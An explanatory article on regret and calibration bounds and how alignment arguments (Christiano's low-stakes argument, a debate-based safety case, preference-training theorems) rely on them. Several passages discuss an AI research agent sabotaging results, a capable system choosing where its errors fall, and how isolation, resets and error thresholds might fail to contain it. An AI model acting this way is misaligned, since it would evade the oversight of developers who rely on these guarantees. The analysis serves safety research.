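# Do Approximate Regret and Calibration Guarantees Lead to Safe Decisions?

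## What regret and calibration measure, and what safety requires

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies long sequences of decisions, in which a learner repeatedly makes a prediction or picks an action and then sees the result. The two main measures of performance are regret and calibration. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy it could have used from the start. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Some algorithms provably achieve low regret or good calibration even when an opponent chooses the data to make them fail.

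Some AI safety researchers use proofs like these to argue that a system cannot go very wrong if it provably does almost as well as the best of a set of trusted strategies. Whether that follows depends on how much worse than the best strategy the system can do under the guarantee, and on which harms it is meant to avoid.

### Prediction with expert advice

The standard setting is a game of $T$ rounds with $N$ experts. An expert can be any source of recommendations: a human forecaster, a statistical model, or just a fixed action such as "always sell". In each round:

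1. The learner picks an expert to follow, possibly at random.
2. An adversary gives every expert a loss between 0 and 1. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not the outcome of the current random draw.
3. The learner sees all the losses and suffers the loss of the expert it followed.

No real adversary has to exist. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, make no assumption about where the sequence of events comes from, so their results hold for the weather and for a hostile trader alike. Write $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of expert $i$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the expert the learner followed. Regret is then

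$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)\;-\;\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, regret is the number of extra mistakes. A learner is called no-regret if $R_T/T$ goes to zero on every sequence of events.

The second sum uses the losses that actually occurred. The comparison assumes that the environment would have acted the same way had the learner chosen differently (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*). This assumption is harmless when the learner is forecasting rain, but much less so when it faces an opponent who watches it.

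A learner that uses no randomness cannot guarantee vanishing regret. Suppose it uses the most natural rule and follows whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far. The adversary can work out in advance which expert that will be, so it gives that expert a loss of 1 and all the others 0. The learner then loses 1 in every round, for a total of $T$. Those losses are divided among $N$ experts, so at least one expert has a total loss of at most $T/N$, and with two experts the regret is at least $T/2$. The same argument applies to any deterministic rule, because the adversary can predict what the learner will do. Hartline (2026) states this as a theorem in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*: the worst-case regret of any deterministic learner is at least half a unit per round, however many rounds are played.

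### Hedge

The standard remedy is an algorithm called Hedge, or exponential weights. It keeps a weight for each expert and works as follows.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Follow each expert with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. When the losses arrive, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss and $\eta$ is a positive number, the learning rate.
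4. Go back to step 2.

Here is a run of three rounds with experts A, B and C. The learning rate is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight.

| Round | Weights (A, B, C) | Probabilities | Losses | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 |

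The learner's expected loss comes to 1.82. The best expert, A, lost 1, so the regret is 0.82.

The proof that this works in general is short enough to follow. Let $L$ be the learner's total expected loss and $L^*$ the total loss of the best expert. The sum of all weights starts at $N$. By the end it is still at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, because the best expert alone has that much weight left. Meanwhile every round in which the learner expects to lose $\bar\ell$ multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell+\eta^2/8}$: when the learner does badly, much of the weight sits on experts who did badly, and the algorithm cuts it. Putting the two facts together gives $e^{-\eta L^*}\le N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$, and taking logarithms,

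$$L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small learning rate makes the first term large, since the learner is slow to find the good expert. A large one makes the second term large, since the learner overreacts to noise. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and it gives the bound that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove:

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.043, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most 107 extra mistakes, or about 1% of rounds. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derive a bound exactly twice as large by a simpler route. A much better bound is not possible, because Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when $N$ and $T$ are large, an adversary can force essentially this much regret on any randomised learner.

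A safety argument that uses the figure of 107 must also state its conditions. The figure bounds the expected loss. Unlucky random draws can push the actual loss higher, and a bound that holds with 99% probability has to allow for another 152 mistakes. The figure also assumes that the learner knows $T$ in advance and tunes $\eta$ to it. A learner that adjusts its rate as it goes, without knowing $T$, has a bound of about 215. Finally, the figure assumes that no single loss exceeds 1. If a single loss can be as large as $h$, the whole bound is multiplied by $h$.

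The bound does not restrict when the extra mistakes occur. A learner that makes one of them every 93 rounds meets it, and so does a learner that makes all 107 in a row. The bound also does not limit the total number of mistakes. If the best of the ten experts is wrong 4,000 times, a learner that is wrong 4,107 times is still within the guarantee.

### Swap regret

Regret is a comparison with one fixed action, and a learner can pass that test while keeping a bad habit. Swap regret catches the habit. It is the most the learner would have gained from a rule of the form "whenever I played $a$, play $f(a)$ instead", with a replacement $f(a)$ for each action:

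$$\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(a_t)-\ell_t(f(a_t))\big].$$

Suppose a learner has three actions. Over 100 rounds it plays A half the time and B half the time, and the total losses of the three actions look like this:

| | Rounds | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the learner played A | 50 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| When the learner played B | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

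The learner lost 20 while playing A and 20 while playing B, for a total of 40. The best fixed action, C, also loses 40, so the regret is zero. But switching every play of A to C would have reduced the loss to 30, so the swap regret is 10.

Swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, as *On Local Regret* (2012) explains, because replacing every action with one fixed action is among the allowed swap rules. But an algorithm can have low ordinary regret and high swap regret, as Hedge does in an example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. In that example, action C does terribly for the first two thirds of the game and then becomes the best of the three actions. Hedge weighs actions by their total losses since the beginning, so it continues to give C little weight. In the last third, it still plays B at least a third of the time, and each time it incurs one more unit of loss than it would have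 with C. Hedge's swap regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, at a rate of at least about $T/9$, while its ordinary regret per round goes to zero.

Hartline describes a learner that achieves vanishing swap regret by running one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy handles the rounds in which the learner plays its action, so it quickly detects when that action stops performing well.

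### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration has to do with stated probabilities, whatever anyone does with them. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which it states a probability $p$, the event happens a fraction $p$ of the time. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. Following the notation of Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, let $n(p)$ be the number of times the forecaster states $p$ and $m(p)$ the number of those times that the event happens. The expected calibration error is

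$$\frac1T\sum_{p}\big|\,m(p)-p\,n(p)\,\big|.$$

Theorists usually leave out the division by $T$ and put bounds on the sum. A record of 100 forecasts might look like this:

| Stated probability | Times stated | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Events too many or too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 3 |

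The last column adds up to 6, so the expected calibration error is 6/100, or 0.06. An error of zero doesn't require much skill, because a forecaster can achieve it by stating the long-run frequency of rain every day.

Tiny changes in the forecasts can also change the measure sharply. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the example of a sequence in which the event happens exactly half the time. A forecaster who always states 0.5 has an error of zero. If the forecaster shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount, every forecast becomes its own category with a single outcome, either 0 or 1. The error then rises to about 0.5, though no user of the forecasts could tell the difference. Ji and Gu study smooth calibration error, which fixes this problem by treating nearby forecasts as nearly the same.

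An adversary can also defeat any deterministic forecaster on calibration. It works out the next forecast, makes the event happen if the forecast is below one half, and prevents it otherwise, so every stated probability is off by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can avoid this, with a summed error that grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Dai and Fishelson recount that nobody improved this exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. Dai and Fishelson's own paper gives the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.6629. The best lower bound on the exponent is about 0.544, so the true rate is still unknown. Halving the average calibration error takes about 7.8 times as many rounds under the new bound, compared with 8 times under the old one and 4 times for halving average regret.

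For the smooth version, Ji and Gu prove that the best possible growth is of order $\sqrt T$, the same as for regret, and a deterministic forecaster can reach it. This is consistent with the trick with the adversary. A forecaster can alternate between forecasts just above and just below one half, which makes the adversary's outcomes alternate too, and it is close to calibrated once nearby forecasts are counted together. How hard calibration is therefore depends a good deal on how one measures it.

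### What "approximate" can mean

Real learners meet these standards only approximately, and writers use that word for situations that have little in common.

One source of approximation is a finite horizon. Hedge with 10 experts has an average regret of at most 1.07% after 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.11% after a million if its learning rate is retuned for that horizon. This bound shrinks as the horizon grows, and anyone can compute it for the round at which the system stops.

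A constant error is worse because it doesn't shrink over time. Hedge has one if nobody retunes the learning rate. At the rate of 0.69 in the three-round example, the bound on average regret settles at 0.087. Over a million rounds, that permits about 86,600 extra mistakes, compared with 1,073 for the retuned version. A forecaster also has a constant error if its stated probabilities stay within some fixed distance of the observed frequencies but come no closer. So does a model that stops learning after its release, because more rounds reveal its error without reducing it.

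Some guarantees hold only in the limit, meaning that the error eventually goes to zero but the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, and lists among its drawbacks that its good properties hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they arrive. The paper also shows that a reasoner could be 100% sure of each of two mutually exclusive claims until it can compute the answer, and still have consistent beliefs in the limit. Every deployment lasts a finite time, and a guarantee that holds only in the limit rules out nothing during that time.

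### What safety arguments want

Safety arguments that draw on this theory aim to show that a system has one or more of three properties. The first is that others cannot exploit it. The second is that its beliefs are sensible, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies of events and are consistent with each other. The third is coherent action, meaning that all its choices could come from one set of beliefs and one set of goals, so it does not use resources today on something it will use resources to undo tomorrow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists approximate versions of the first two among the properties that a good reasoner with limited computing power should have.

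Regret and calibration differ from each of these properties. "Exploited" has at least three meanings in the literature, and a system that is safe in one sense can still be exploitable in another.

**Losing to a Dutch book.** A Dutch book is a set of bets, at odds a person has stated, that loses that person money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the central theorem that such a set exists if the stated odds break the rules of probability. Under suitable restrictions on the bets, the converse also holds, so no such set exists if the odds obey the rules. Probabilities that obey the rules are called coherent. In an example from one of the encyclopedia's supplements, someone assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. A bookmaker sells them a one-dollar bet on each, for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of the bets pays,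 so they lose two cents whether or not the claim is true.

Calibration is no protection against this. Consider a forecaster who answers two questions every day, how likely rain is and how likely a dry day is, with this record:

| Days | Stated chance of rain | Stated chance of a dry day | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 30 |
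| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50 |

The forecaster stated a 0.6 chance of rain on 200 days, and 120 of them were wet. The other three forecasts also matched the observed frequencies, so the expected calibration error is zero on both questions. But on half of the days the two probabilities do not add up to one, and a bookmaker could take 20 cents from the forecaster each time. The forecaster loses this money only if someone places the bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to take advantage.

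**Being manipulable.** Here the exploiter is an opponent in a repeated game, and the measure is the opponent's gain. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent can earn by committing to one fixed strategy, which may involve chance, when the learner settles on its best response. Hartline calls a learner manipulable if in some game an opponent can beat that value by a margin per round that does not vanish. Hedge is manipulable, but learners with vanishing swap regret are not, at least in games where both sides' payoffs are common knowledge. A learner that is not manipulable can still do poorly, because an opponent can lead any no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome, which may itself be poor for the learner.

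*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) treats a system's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy or sell. Under its definition, a trader exploits the system if the possible value of the trader's holdings grows without limit while the trader's possible losses stay limited.

The verdicts can differ. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to a dry day is coherent, so there is no Dutch book. But if it rains on 90% of days, a trader who buys the rain bet every morning makes an average of 40 cents a day for as long as the forecaster keeps giving those probabilities. A forecaster who states 0.51 and 0.51 only once is open to a Dutch book, but the trader's total profit is two cents. The rate at which profit grows also matters. A trader whose profit after $T$ days is $\sqrt T$ dollars has earned 1,000 dollars after a million days and will go on earning without limit, so this counts as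 exploiting the system. An opponent in a game whose extra gain grew at the same rate would not be manipulating the learner, because the gain averages a tenth of a cent per round after a million rounds and is still falling.

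## Alignment arguments that rest on regret and error bounds

In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) builds a safety argument on regret bounds that grow like $\sqrt T$, such as Hedge's. He argues that if a small number of decisions can't do much harm, developers can let an AI system make mistakes and retrain it, and the total damage will stay small. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute adapted his bound for a proposed safety argument and added a term for the mistakes that training never removes.

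### The low-stakes argument

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is demanding, because AI systems must be unable to corrupt the training process or take control of resources from humans before developers can train bad behaviour away.

Two quantities make the idea precise. The stakes, $\rho$, are the largest difference in expected utility between any two outputs the system could give at one step. The delay, $k$, is the number of decisions the system makes before new data can affect it: by decision $t+k$, developers have trained it on everything up to decision $t$. The product $\rho k$ is then the damage the system can do before retraining catches up. Christiano's goal is a total utility within

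$$O(\rho k\sqrt T)$$

of what an aligned model would have achieved over $T$ decisions. The $O$ stands for a constant factor that he leaves open.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 customer emails a day, and each bad answer costs the company at most \$10. If the company retrains it every night, $k$ is about 1,000, and the assistant can do about \$10,000 of damage before a correction. With a constant factor of one, the bound after a year (365,000 emails) is about \$6 million. This bound is useless because the company would lose at most \$3.65 million even if every answer were bad. If the company retrains after every ten emails instead, the bound falls to about \$60,000. In general, the bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds $k^2$.

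Christiano also uses retraining to handle distributional shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. Developers don't have to anticipate difficult cases, because they train the system on the decisions it actually faces. When the company launches a new product, the assistant may describe it wrongly at first, but it adapts once the new emails enter its training data. If each wrong answer does little harm, the mistakes it makes while adapting also do little harm in total.

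The formal argument, which Christiano gives for $k=1$, depends on a careful definition of utility. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves like the aligned model from then on. Write $y_t$ for the system's actual output and $y^*_t$ for the aligned model's. Then $U_0(y^*_0)$ is the value of aligned behaviour throughout, and $U_T(y_T)$ is the value the system really achieves. Giving output $y_t$ and being aligned afterwards is the same course of action as being aligned from step $t+1$, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. The total gap therefore splits into one loss per decision:

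$$U_0(y^*_0)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Suppose aligned behaviour throughout is worth 100. The system's first decision loses 2, so aligned behaviour from then on would bring the total to 98. Its second decision loses nothing and its third loses 1. It ends with 97, and the gap of 3 is the sum of the losses from each decision. No-regret learners keep the sum low over a long series of small losses, which is the remaining step in the argument.

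Unlike ordinary regret, $U_t$ includes the world's reaction to each decision and all the later consequences, so $\rho$ has to include them too. If a single decision can lead to harm that no later good behaviour repairs, $\rho$ is as large as that harm and the bound is useless.

Christiano concedes that nobody can compute $U_t$ in practice, since it may take years to find out which decision was best. He settles for the weaker goal of having the system do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, rather than on every possible sequence of events.

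Christiano also doesn't think that low stakes make AI harmless. Even in a world whose safeguards forced every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could do enormous damage if humans could not understand the pieces. Retraining corrects only behavior that the training objective penalizes, so he considers finding a good objective the main difficulty.

### From convex losses to neural networks

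The argument works only if the learner's regret grows like $\sqrt T$. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters slightly to reduce its loss on some examples. This method has a $\sqrt T$ regret bound when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, and Christiano says he cannot prove the bound for neural networks and only expects something like it to hold.

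He expects this partly because, if gradient descent fails to find the best model, that hurts unaligned models as much as aligned ones, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also argues that any good alignment method must already come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this explanation would supply most of what the regret bound needs. He adds that the experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if later ones were not.

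These are reasonable grounds for a research bet, but not a guarantee. The Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the same gap in its 2025 research agenda. According to the agenda, learning theory can show when training gets close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex. The team hopes that newer theories closer to real neural networks will do better.

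Christiano compares each successive version of the model with its own aligned counterpart, whereas regret normally compares a learner with one fixed strategy. He expects similar methods to work here, and points to bounds that compare a learner with the best transformed version of itself. Swap regret is one such comparison.

Reinforcement learning creates another obstacle. The system learns from the rewards its own actions bring, so it cannot always find out how a different strategy would have done. Its regret must therefore in general grow in proportion to $T$, according to Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*. Christiano's argument avoids the general case because $U_t$ compares single decisions, each followed by the same aligned behaviour. The learner has to get only one decision right at a time, but someone has to tell it how good that decision was, counting all its consequences.

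### Regret theorems for training on preferences

Recent theorems cover training methods much closer to those that developers use on language models. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, analyses the following loop:

1. A prompt arrives and the current model produces several responses.
2. An annotator picks the best one.
3. The developer fits a reward function, which scores responses, to all the choices so far.
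4. The developer shifts the original model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far, and returns to step 1.

This is an online form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the annotator compares two responses at a time, it is equivalent to an online form of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the annotator's choices without a separate reward function. Kang proves that the expected total regret stays below a constant, however long the loop runs. This appears far better than a $\sqrt T$ bound.

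The result depends on how regret is defined. Kang looks only at the response that the fitted reward function ranks first, and measures how far its true reward falls short of the best available response. The model in the loop samples its responses, favouring those with high scores, so it does not always give the top one. Kang's measure leaves out any loss caused by this sampling. Wu and colleagues (2025) measured regret for the whole randomised model, using reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and proved a regret bound that grows like $\log T$. Kang's interpretation is that after finitely many rounds, all of the remaining regret in that bound comes from the randomness. A deployed model that still samples its answers can therefore go on giving bad ones after its regret in Kang's sense has stopped growing.

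The theorem also has strong conditions. Prompts must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The true reward function must be among those the learner considers, and the learner must always find the best fit to the data. For every prompt, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin. Assuming a perfect fit avoids the problem Christiano left open, and assuming a fixed distribution rules out the shift his argument was meant to handle. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely when inputs shift or the reward signal is wrong.

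A constant can also be large. Suppose that annotators compare two responses at a time, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and there are about 1,000 distinguishable reward functions. Suppose also that any function that picks a wrong top response has an average log-loss at least 0.1 higher than the true function's when predicting the annotators' choices. Kang's formula then bounds regret at about 800,000 times the largest possible shortfall in reward. Actual regret may be far lower, since the formula covers the worst case, but a safety argument could use only the proven figure.

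The "true reward" in the theorem is whatever hidden function explains the annotators' choices. If annotators reliably prefer a persuasive falsehood to a dull truth, a model that gives them the falsehood has zero regret. Christiano compares against an aligned model, so a theorem of this kind does not solve his problem of finding a good objective. Errors in a learned reward function cause further problems once a system optimises against it.

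### Regret that falls due after deployment

A regret bound doesn't limit when mistakes occur, so many could come after deployment. A commenter pressed Christiano on this in the discussion under *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, zhukeepa's July 2018 post on the forum LessWrong. At the time, Christiano planned to build a strong overseer out of many calls to a weaker model, and to train the model on the overseer's judgements. The overseer would also search for inputs on which the current model would behave badly.

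The commenter began with a hopeful argument that if total regret cannot exceed a bound of about $\sqrt T$, and training has already reached that bound, deployment can add little more. For example, if the bound is exactly $\sqrt T$, a learner that reaches it after a million decisions has a regret of 1,000. Its regret cannot reach 2,000 until it has made four million decisions, so the next 1,000 units of regret would take at least three million more decisions.

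Christiano answered that using up the allowed mistakes in training is "extremely infeasible". Developers don't know the exact bound, and they would have to find every mistake the model could make.

On this basis, the commenter objected that if the regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and still satisfy the guarantee. Developers therefore cannot repeat a task and conclude that at least one answer is probably right.

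Christiano conceded that 1,000 bad results in a row are possible, but replied that he needs only a lower bound on average performance over the sequence of tasks the model actually faces. To guarantee one good result, the overseer would have to run the task 1,001 times, which would probably still take a tiny fraction of the total training time.

This reply works if the overseer is searching for an input that makes a model misbehave. One success is enough, because developers can check the input, and the other 1,000 runs only use up computing time. If the 1,001 runs are instead separate pieces of advice that people act on, a guarantee that one of them is good helps very little. The reply also assumes that developers know roughly how much regret remains, and Christiano had just said that they don't know the exact bound.

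The commenter also worried that the errors still allowed by the regret bound could occur at any time after deployment. Correcting them would take human feedback, which could be very slow compared with how fast AI systems act. Developers would then have to choose between falling behind their competitors and continuing without enough oversight. Christiano agreed that a shift in inputs could have this effect, and said that this is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned system can get its new training data directly from the world. He thought that if his overall approach worked at all, there was a more than 50% chance that the humans' role could shrink to answering small, simple questions or disappear. Elsewhere in the thread, he accepted that a system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until developers add corrective data, and that such correction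 would generally be impossible for catastrophic failures.

The size of the regret bound also matters. Hedge's bound grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of strategies in the comparison. If the comparison includes every strategy describable in a million bits, $\ln N$ is about 693,000, and the bound permits a mistake in every round for the first 347,000 rounds or so. When the commenter raised the problem of very large classes, Christiano replied that the number of strategies enters only through its logarithm. A separate factor depends on how many options a learner must try before it gets a useful signal, and he hoped that expert demonstrations would keep this factor small. By his account, a developer who evaluates only a random 1% of decisions also gets a regret bound 100 times as large as one who evaluates them all.

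He thought developers could test by experiment whether learning was fast enough, without needing a proof. An experiment can show that a model has learned quickly so far, but not how much regret the theorem still allows.

### Debate and the error that training leaves

Christiano's derivation assumes a perfect objective. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an objective that people might be able to supply in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. Their safety case covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, where the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

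Developers would train the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question, a simulated human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. In the version the paper has in mind, one debater breaks an answer down into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. If the rules are good, honesty is the best strategy for both. The safety case then makes four claims:

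1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate stays below a slightly higher figure, $\varepsilon$, because training continues.
4. At an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

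The second claim is that skilled debaters in a real debate, which follows a single branch of argument, reach nearly the same answers as a full debate would, and that those answers are mostly true. In a full debate, which would be too long for anyone to hold, the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch.

The errors in $\varepsilon'$ come from several places. Training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, some truths are hard to defend by step-by-step argument, and human judges have biases. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over training, but systematic ones stay. More rounds of the same training do not remove them, so they add up in proportion to the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the overall claim could take the form of a regret bound of

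$$O(\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T).$$

With $\rho=k=1$, an error rate $\varepsilon'$ of 0.001 and constant factors of one, the two terms compare as follows.

| Decisions ($T$) | $\rho k\sqrt T$ | $\rho\varepsilon' T$ | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 100 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0011 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.00101 |

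The two terms are equal at one million decisions. After that the second term dominates, and the permitted average loss levels off at 0.001 per decision. Christiano could say that the gap under his own bound, which lacks that term, eventually becomes small if a deployment lasts long enough relative to the stakes. With the second term, the total permitted damage grows almost in proportion to the length of the deployment, so a longer deployment is more dangerous in total.

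In general, the terms cross at $T=(k/\varepsilon')^2$. The stakes cancel out because lowering $\rho$ reduces both terms by the same factor. Faster retraining reduces only the first term. To reduce the second without lowering the stakes, developers need a more accurate training signal. Halving $\varepsilon'$ makes the crossing point four times later.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind. The largest gap is in the first claim. A system that never tries some highly rewarded strategies can appear to be at equilibrium when it is not, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They also lack evidence that small perturbations leave the outcome of a long debate unchanged.

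### Random errors and chosen errors

An error rate has the same weakness as a regret bound because it limits how many mistakes a system makes, but not which decisions they affect. Learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random draws from the inputs. UK AISI warns that the worst case for safety is a capable system that can control where it fails.

If a system makes a million decisions with an error rate of 0.001, it makes 1,000 mistakes. If 1,000 of the decisions are important and the mistakes fall at random, about one mistake affects an important decision. In the worst case, the system gets all 1,000 important decisions wrong with the same measured error rate.

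UK AISI mentions averaging over many outputs as a simple safeguard, but this too works less well when errors are correlated. If three answers are each wrong with probability 0.001, the majority is wrong about three times in a million when the errors are independent, but once in a thousand when all three are always wrong together. A participant in the 2018 discussion made this objection to splitting big tasks into small decisions, and thought a flawed model was more likely to make correlated mistakes than independent ones.

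Because Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the training signal fails, they treat every error as if it led to the worst possible outcome. They try to make deployment safe under this assumption by limiting what the agent can do. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for about 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. Developers reset the datacentre after each run and use the paper only if it passes repeated debates about whether it is true. These measures are meant to ensure that sabotage would require at least $Z$ bad actions, more than the agent can take in one run.

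Suppose a run has 5,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $Z$ is 20. The expected number of bad actions is 5. If errors are random and independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about one in three million. But over 1,000 runs the same error rate allows 5,000 bad actions, and 20 in one run would be only 0.4% of that total. The one-in-three-million figure is therefore valid only if the error rate holds within every run. A regret bound controls the average over many runs, so it cannot guarantee this on its own. Buhl and colleagues do recognise a related condition, that runs must be isolated from each other, or errors could accumulate from one run to the next.

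The threshold $Z$ matters for Christiano's version too. Suppose that 20 bad actions together cause a disaster and 19 cause no harm. In his accounting, the first 19 cause no loss, because aligned behaviour afterwards would still prevent the disaster, and the twentieth causes all of it. The value of $\rho$ is then the size of the disaster. Stakes are low in his sense only if no single decision can do great harm, whatever mistakes came before it.

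Treating every error as the worst possible may be too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues suggest that human judges may be less likely to miss an error the more severe it is, in which case the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. This is plausible for obvious blunders, but they offer it as a hope and give no measurements. UK AISI's team is also working on debate rules for judges who are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. Under these rules, a debate would report uncertainty if errors on a well-chosen set of questions of that size could reverse the answer. This would replace the assumption of random errors with a weaker one, but fewer questions would get answers.

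None of this extends to settings where a few bad actions are enough for disaster. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail there, since developers cannot wait for a mistake and then train it away. They raise the idea of applying the training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, but are far from confident that it will work. In her research programme, Vanessa Kosoy seeks guarantees against catastrophes directly, which requires different starting assumptions.

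## Theorems on regret: opponents who adapt to the learner

A regret bound limits a system's losses by its own measure, without directly limiting anyone else's gains. An opponent who knows how the system learns can use that knowledge to plan a series of moves.

The benchmark for such planning is the Stackelberg value. This is the most that the opponent, called the leader, can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, such as "play Up 60% of the time", when the learner best responds to it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader can earn much more than this against some no-regret learners by varying the strategy over time.

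### A leader who changes course halfway

In their example game, which Hartline also uses, the leader chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second. The payoff of 0.1 stands for any small positive number $\varepsilon$.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the combination of Down and Right, which pays 2. But a learner who expects Down will play Mid, so no fixed strategy gets the leader there:

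| Leader's probability of Up | Learner's best response | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.91 | Right | Below 0 |
| Above 0.91 | Left | 0 |

At exactly 0.5, the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right, and the leader gets 0 if the learner picks Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the leader plays Up for the first half of a 10,000-round game and Down for the second half. The learner always plays the action with the best total so far.

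| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader earns | Learner earns | Totals of Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 0 | 500 | 500, −5,000, 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Down | Left | 0 | −500 | 0, −4,500, 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Down | Right | 9,000 | 0 | −4,500, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The strategy works because Mid accumulates large losses in the first half. Mid is the best response to Down, but recovering those losses takes the whole second half, and the learner plays Right in the meantime.

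The learner's regret is zero throughout the game because its total always equals that of the best fixed action so far, so anyone monitoring its regret would see nothing wrong. Hedge shifts its probabilities more gradually than this learner, which lowers the leader's payoff in a short game, but the loss per round vanishes as the game gets longer. Deng and colleagues prove the result for all "mean-based" learners, which rarely play an action whose past total is well below the best. An opponent can easily predict such a learner just by tracking the totals. Deng and colleagues leave open how to compute the leader's best plan in general, so other games may allow worse manipulation than this one.

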